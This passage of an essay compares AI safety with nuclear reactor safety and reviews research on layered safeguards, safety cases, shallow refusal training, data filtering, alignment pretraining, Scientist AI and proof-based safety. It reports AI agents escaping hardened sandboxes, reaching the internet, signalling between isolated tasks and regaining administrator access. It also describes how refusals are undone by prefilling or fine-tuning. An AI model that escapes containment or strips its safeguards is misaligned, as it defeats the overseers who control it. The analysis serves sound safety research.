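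Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this lack of understanding is decisive. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* points out that the first reactor had almost none of the precautions now associated with nuclear safety. It stood in a major city without a containment building, inspectors or a thick rulebook. James Conant, a senior government science official, reportedly turned white when he heard about it. In their view, the experiment was safe because Fermi had worked out beforehand how the pile would behave, and no number of inspectors could have made up for not understanding the physics.

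Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that experts can be wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test released three times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers know far less about their models than Fermi knew about chain reactions. They conclude that developers should stop until the science is better, and that disagreement among experts about where the danger begins is a reason for more caution.

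Chernobyl supports part of the argument, since its operators did not know what the limit on the reactivity margin was for. But Fermi's group had safeguards as well as knowledge. The CANDU reactors at Bruce ran safely for years before engineers discovered an important contributor to their worst potential accident. Large margins can sometimes protect a machine that its designers only partly understand.

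A safeguard may also depend more on knowledge of the model's surroundings than of the model itself. To keep a model off the internet, engineers need to know every connection out of the building, but they don't need to know what the model is computing. This is a more manageable problem, although in July OpenAI's engineers did not know all the routes out of their own sandboxes. When they later had their strongest models attack the rebuilt environment, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding such routes in a test is much better than finding them in an accident, but it doesn't show that none are left.

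The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends combining safer training, filters, monitoring and preparation outside the company for harm the other layers don't prevent, because no current safeguard is reliable alone. This approach doesn't require anyone to understand a model completely, but the layers must fail for different reasons, and people must survive the failures and learn from them, as airlines have done.

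*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, recommends requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. These would cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

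Applying the requirement to training is better than checking a model only before release, because the July agents came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But a safety case can become the kind of paperwork that Yudkowsky and Soares criticise. A British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A safety case is most useful when someone other than the developer can challenge it and stop the training if the argument fails.

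The choice between layered safeguards and waiting depends partly on how bad a failure could be. The Hugging Face attack did damage, but OpenAI could investigate it and correct its safeguards. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with AI much more capable than people, and they think people could not recover from its first serious failure. In that case, layered safeguards would have to work the first time, against a system more capable than any engineers had tested them on.

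### Where the reactor comparison holds and where it breaks

Reactors and AI systems can both contain feedback that grows faster than people can respond, and in both, safeguards can be too slow, share a weakness or be off when needed. But an AI system is easier to control in several ways. Developers can restore an earlier version, keep records of everything it wrote and did, and stop it without having to remove decay heat. They can also safely repeat an accident with different safeguards, which was impossible after Chernobyl. OpenAI added new safeguards and replayed past sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they still missed to be minor.

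Some feedback loops are also slow. The one in which AI speeds up AI research takes months, so a company or government has time to measure it and intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares see another possible advantage. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* notes that engineers can't choose a reactor's physics, but people who fully understood AI could choose much of how a model works. It adds that nobody is close to that understanding.

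Hazards created by a model can remain after it is stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on the company's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Unlike the decay heat in a reactor, such material doesn't fade by itself, so someone has to find and remove it.

The greatest difference is that an AI agent can search for a safeguard's weak points. A valve may fail once in a million operations, and engineers can usually treat those failures as random. If a filter also failed on one attempt in a million, and 1,200 agents each made 1,000 different attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be about 70 per cent. It could be higher if the agents shared what they learned. Failure rates from ordinary use are therefore a poor guide to how a safeguard will perform against a capable agent that is trying to get past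 it.

Copying makes this worse. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a laboratory that builds one nuclear weapon cannot deploy 100,000 copies a week later, whereas a developer can copy a model as many times as its computers allow. Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's filters or monitors and retrain it to remove its refusals, and nobody can recall every copy. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones with public weights, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot pause it, and the only protections left from the developer are those built into the weights, which users can remove.

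## Building safety into the AI model itself

Aydin and colleagues think a model's refusals are easy to remove because developers teach it good conduct only after it has acquired most of its abilities. They want values and abilities to develop together from the first token of training, and they cite Chernobyl as part of their argument.

### The argument from Chernobyl

One argument for building safety into AI models is based on the history of nuclear reactors. On this account, early reactors had inherent weaknesses, and the external devices meant to contain them failed at Chernobyl. Engineers then learned that such devices are not enough to make an unsafe design safe, and turned to reactors that are safe by design. The argument concludes that AI developers are repeating the mistake by adding values late, and should train them in from the start.

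Chernobyl is weak evidence against better safeguards because the reactor's shutdown rods were badly designed. Not all engineers drew the lesson that Aydin and colleagues describe, since Canada kept the CANDU's positive void coefficient and Russia still runs RBMKs. Kletz's lectures and the EBR-II tests also show that work on inherently safer designs had begun before the accident.

It is easier to defend the weaker lesson that engineers sometimes have to change a machine before a safeguard can control it, as they did when they reduced the RBMK's void effect. Reactor history is not enough to determine whether language models must also be changed before safeguards can control them.

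Aydin and colleagues attribute the late stage at which models are trained in values to the field's history. Early models were so weak that developers mainly wanted to make them more capable. When the models' conduct became a concern, developers added a fix to their existing training procedure. This history explains the order of training but doesn't show that the order is wrong.

Their alternative, "model raising", would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single narrator. The model would see an account of someone sitting down to read *Moby Dick* instead of the bare text. The narrator would learn from teachers and relatives in conversation, and simple material would come before difficult dilemmas. They expect such a model to have trouble using its skills against its values, because it would have learned both together. They present this as a sketch, without experiments.

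Existing models would do the rewriting, in a closed setting where nobody tries to subvert them. Those models were trained in values at a late stage, so the plan depends, at least at first, on the method it is meant to replace.

### Making safe AI instead of making AI safe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants developers to make safe AI rather than build AI and then try to make it safe. According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, he has argued since the 1990s that a fairly simple change of approach would reduce AI's risks and maximise its benefits.

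Russell's main concern is the goal that developers give a machine. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the example of programs that choose what people see on social media, typically to maximize clicks. Such a program can get more clicks by making its users more predictable than by learning what they like. Russell would instead build machines that try to satisfy human preferences but remain uncertain what those preferences are.

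Uncertainty about whether an action is good could give a machine a reason of its own to leave its user in charge. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the user can recognise a bad action and stop it, letting the user decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The machine's reason to defer disappears if it becomes certain that the action is good, and weakens if the user often misjudges.

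Aydin and colleagues would change the text a model is trained on but keep the usual training task of predicting the next token. Russell would make a deeper change, to the machine's objective. This is also harder to apply to a language model, because developers don't write its goals as a formula they could replace.

### Is post-training an add-on?

Filters and monitors are add-ons because they work outside the model. Post-training changes the model's weights, so in that sense it is part of the design. But those changes may barely affect what the model learned in pretraining.

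Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that forcing a model to begin its answers with a few words of refusal can make it look almost safe, even if it has had no safety training. They gave 330 harmful requests to versions of Llama-2 and Gemma without safety training, each with about 7 billion weights. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests and Gemma to 85.4 per cent. When the researchers forced the same models to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent.

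They then measured how far safety training had shifted the models' probabilities at each position in a harmful answer, and found most of the change in the first few tokens. The trained models' rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50 per cent as an attacker supplied more of the opening of a harmful answer. Retraining the safety-trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent in six small updates.

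Qi and colleagues suggest that training rewards the shortcut of opening with a refusal. Once a model does this reliably, it almost never produces a harmful opening during training, so it doesn't learn to recover from one. When they added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, the model often became more resistant to attacks.

Later work also suggests that post-training need not be so shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged post-training that made unsafe tokens less likely throughout an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, it suppressed them 2.7 times as strongly on average as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful answers become easier to distinguish by the model's internal activity as they get longer. This signal is faint in ordinary text but strong when someone inserts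 the marker that normally opens the model's turn.

Even so, deeper refusals do not remove the model's ability to do what it refuses to do. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers can consistently undo existing protections against retraining within several hundred updates, often fewer. Post-training is therefore part of the design for ordinary users, who can't alter the weights, but closer to a removable add-on for someone who can retrain the model.

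### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, since a model can't reveal what it never learned. Kletz ranked this kind of approach above added protection. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list. This removed 8 or 9 per cent of documents. A weaker filter sent some of these documents to a second program for further checking. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

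It was hard to measure what the models had learned, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard test, which has four answers per question. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer correctly from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

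The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant through 10,000 updates, more than ten times as many as the best post-training methods could withstand. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material.

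This resistance has limits. The retraining took about 17 hours on two advanced chips and used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. An attacker could cheaply continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the relatively harmless material in their tests had cost over $200,000 to prepare.

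Filtering also did not stop models from using dangerous information they were given. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the internet could find such passages itself.

### Teaching good conduct during pretraining

Removing text from the training data works less well against bad conduct than against specialised knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models of 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of it. After the same kind of safety post-training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained the models further on ordinary mathematics problems and tested them again.

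| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the conduct is harmful | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful passages | 8.4% |

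The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on everything, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. The researchers could also use the warning tags to steer the model as it wrote, by discarding continuations likely to lead to a tag. That steering is an add-on, because anyone running the weights can leave it out.

Maini and colleagues tested their models against retraining on harmless examples, but a determined attacker would use harmful ones. O'Brien and colleagues retested some of the models, and the one they examined did not consistently resist such attacks better than unfiltered models. It was also vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of the unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as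 rudeness or willingness to help with a crime.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI teach models to behave badly. They trained four models of 6.9 billion weights, varying only the text about AI. They gave the models dilemmas with two options, such as whether an AI should build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered this to 31 per cent, and adding invented documents about misbehaving AI raised it to 51 per cent. Adding documents about AI that behaved well in difficult situations lowered it to 9 per cent, although these made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

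The researchers had written those documents around the same dilemmas, so the model might have just learned the answers. But the rate of bad choices also fell from 40 to 6 per cent on separate dilemmas that the documents did not cover. The benefit lasted through post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about good AI chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

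These results only partly support training values in from the start of pretraining. In one comparison after post-training, a model that received the good examples throughout its training chose badly 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that received about a tenth as many, all in the last 1 per cent of pretraining. Waiting until after pretraining may weaken safety more. When Maini and colleagues introduced their warning tags only in post-training, about 30 per cent of harmful requests succeeded after the mathematics training, compared with 8 per cent when the tags were introduced in pretraining.

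The good examples did not protect Tice and colleagues' models from emergent misalignment. Choosing between two written options is also a weak test of how an agent would act over a long task. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading ones, and neither tested the first-person training text that Aydin and colleagues propose.

### A system that predicts but has no goals

Yoshua Bengio wants developers to build a different kind of AI system. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop what he calls Scientist AI. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported that LawZero had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million. Scientist AI would estimate how likely events are without preferring any outcome, a principle LawZero describes as separating understanding from preference.

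LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarises a mathematical argument that Bengio's team published in July. Today's models learn by imitating people and then by earning approval, and the team thinks either method could give a model unintended goals. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training text as evidence that someone made a claim, and look for the best explanation of why they made it. It would therefore not have to adopt the writer's beliefs or aims.

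Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will fail, and customers then withdraw their money and make it fail. If training rewarded the predictor for being right, it could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Bengio's team would cut this feedback loop during training, so a controller would not have to manage it.

The team argues that serious deception would require many coordinated false answers, and that the training would penalise them. Under a standard logarithmic score, for example, reporting a 10 per cent chance of harm when the true chance is 30 per cent lowers the score by about 0.15 points per question on average. Over 100 such questions the loss would be about 15 points, and nothing in the training would offset it.

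The argument depends on developers producing a system that meets its conditions. They could reintroduce the feedback by accident, for instance by choosing between versions by how much users liked them. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a successful Scientist AI would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. For example, a user could ask it which plan would work and give the answer to a program that carries out plans.

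In July 2026 LawZero presented its work on Scientist AI as a foundation and proposed experiments to test its assumptions. It expects one of the main uses to be checking what other AI systems do and blocking harmful actions. In that role, Scientist AI would be an outside safeguard, though perhaps a more trustworthy one than a monitor trained the same way as the model it checks.

### Safety by mathematical proof

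In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will satisfy the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on how much an action can raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing.

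The control theory of unstable machines offers a simple case. A machine with growth rate p and an immediate correction of strength k follows dx/dt = (p − k)x. Let V = x², which measures how far the machine is from its operating point. Then

dV/dt = 2(p − k)x²

If k is larger than p, V shrinks whenever x is not zero, so the machine always returns to its operating point. Engineers call V a Lyapunov function. Finding one for a complicated system can be very hard, but checking it is often much easier, so an AI could search for one and have a small, trusted program check it.

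The proof applies only to the equation. If the real machine has a delay that the equation omits, it may still go out of control. Guaranteed safe AI therefore assumes that people can describe the relevant part of the world accurately, define harm well enough and find proofs of manageable size, and that everyone will use the verifier. These assumptions are reasonable for some software but much harder to justify for an assistant that can talk to anybody about anything.

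Dalrymple tried to develop the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 and originally aimed to show that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

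In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million intended for that work would go to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thought international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time. The programme, due to end in late 2027, now focuses on using AI to produce verified software, hardware and control systems, starting with cybersecurity. These systems could make power grids and computer networks harder to attack, but they would not make a general-purpose model safe by design, and neither would the original gatekeeper, which would have checked an AI's output from outside.

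### The missing negative coefficient

Nobody has found a property of language models that counteracts misconduct the way a reactor's negative coefficient counteracts a rise in power. The internal signal in *Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest in one respect, because it becomes clearer as a harmful answer continues. But something else has to read the signal and stop the answer.

Aydin and colleagues hope for a stronger effect, in which a model could not function without its values. No experiment has shown this. Tice and colleagues made their models more likely to choose well, but even a strong tendency to choose well may not be self-correcting. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is closer to the IAEA's idea of inherent safety because it removes one hazard at the source, although anyone can bring that hazard back by supplying the missing information.

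Values that are hard to remove would also be hard to correct. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to state human values precisely for a machine, and hope that a model could absorb them from examples, as children do. But the model that rewrites the examples would pass on its own mistakes, which would be more firmly fixed in the new model. Correcting them might mean repeating the training from the start, and each small model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. Revisions would take much less computing if the examples were added near the end of pretraining.

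Building safety into a model may also make it less capable. The models trained on text about good AI scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests, and one of them fell from 85 to 74 per cent on a set of school science questions. Tice and colleagues think better mixtures of text could reduce the loss. A model without dangerous biological knowledge is also less useful to legitimate researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could give trusted users a separate database, but the company would again have to control who has access.

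Aydin and colleagues concede that early training in values may well not be enough by itself, but they think early and late training could each compensate for some of the other's flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found this kind of benefit when they combined filtering with circuit breaking. The combination resisted some attacks better than either method alone, and circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using dangerous passages they were given. But when the researchers both retrained the models and supplied the passages, every combination they tested failed.
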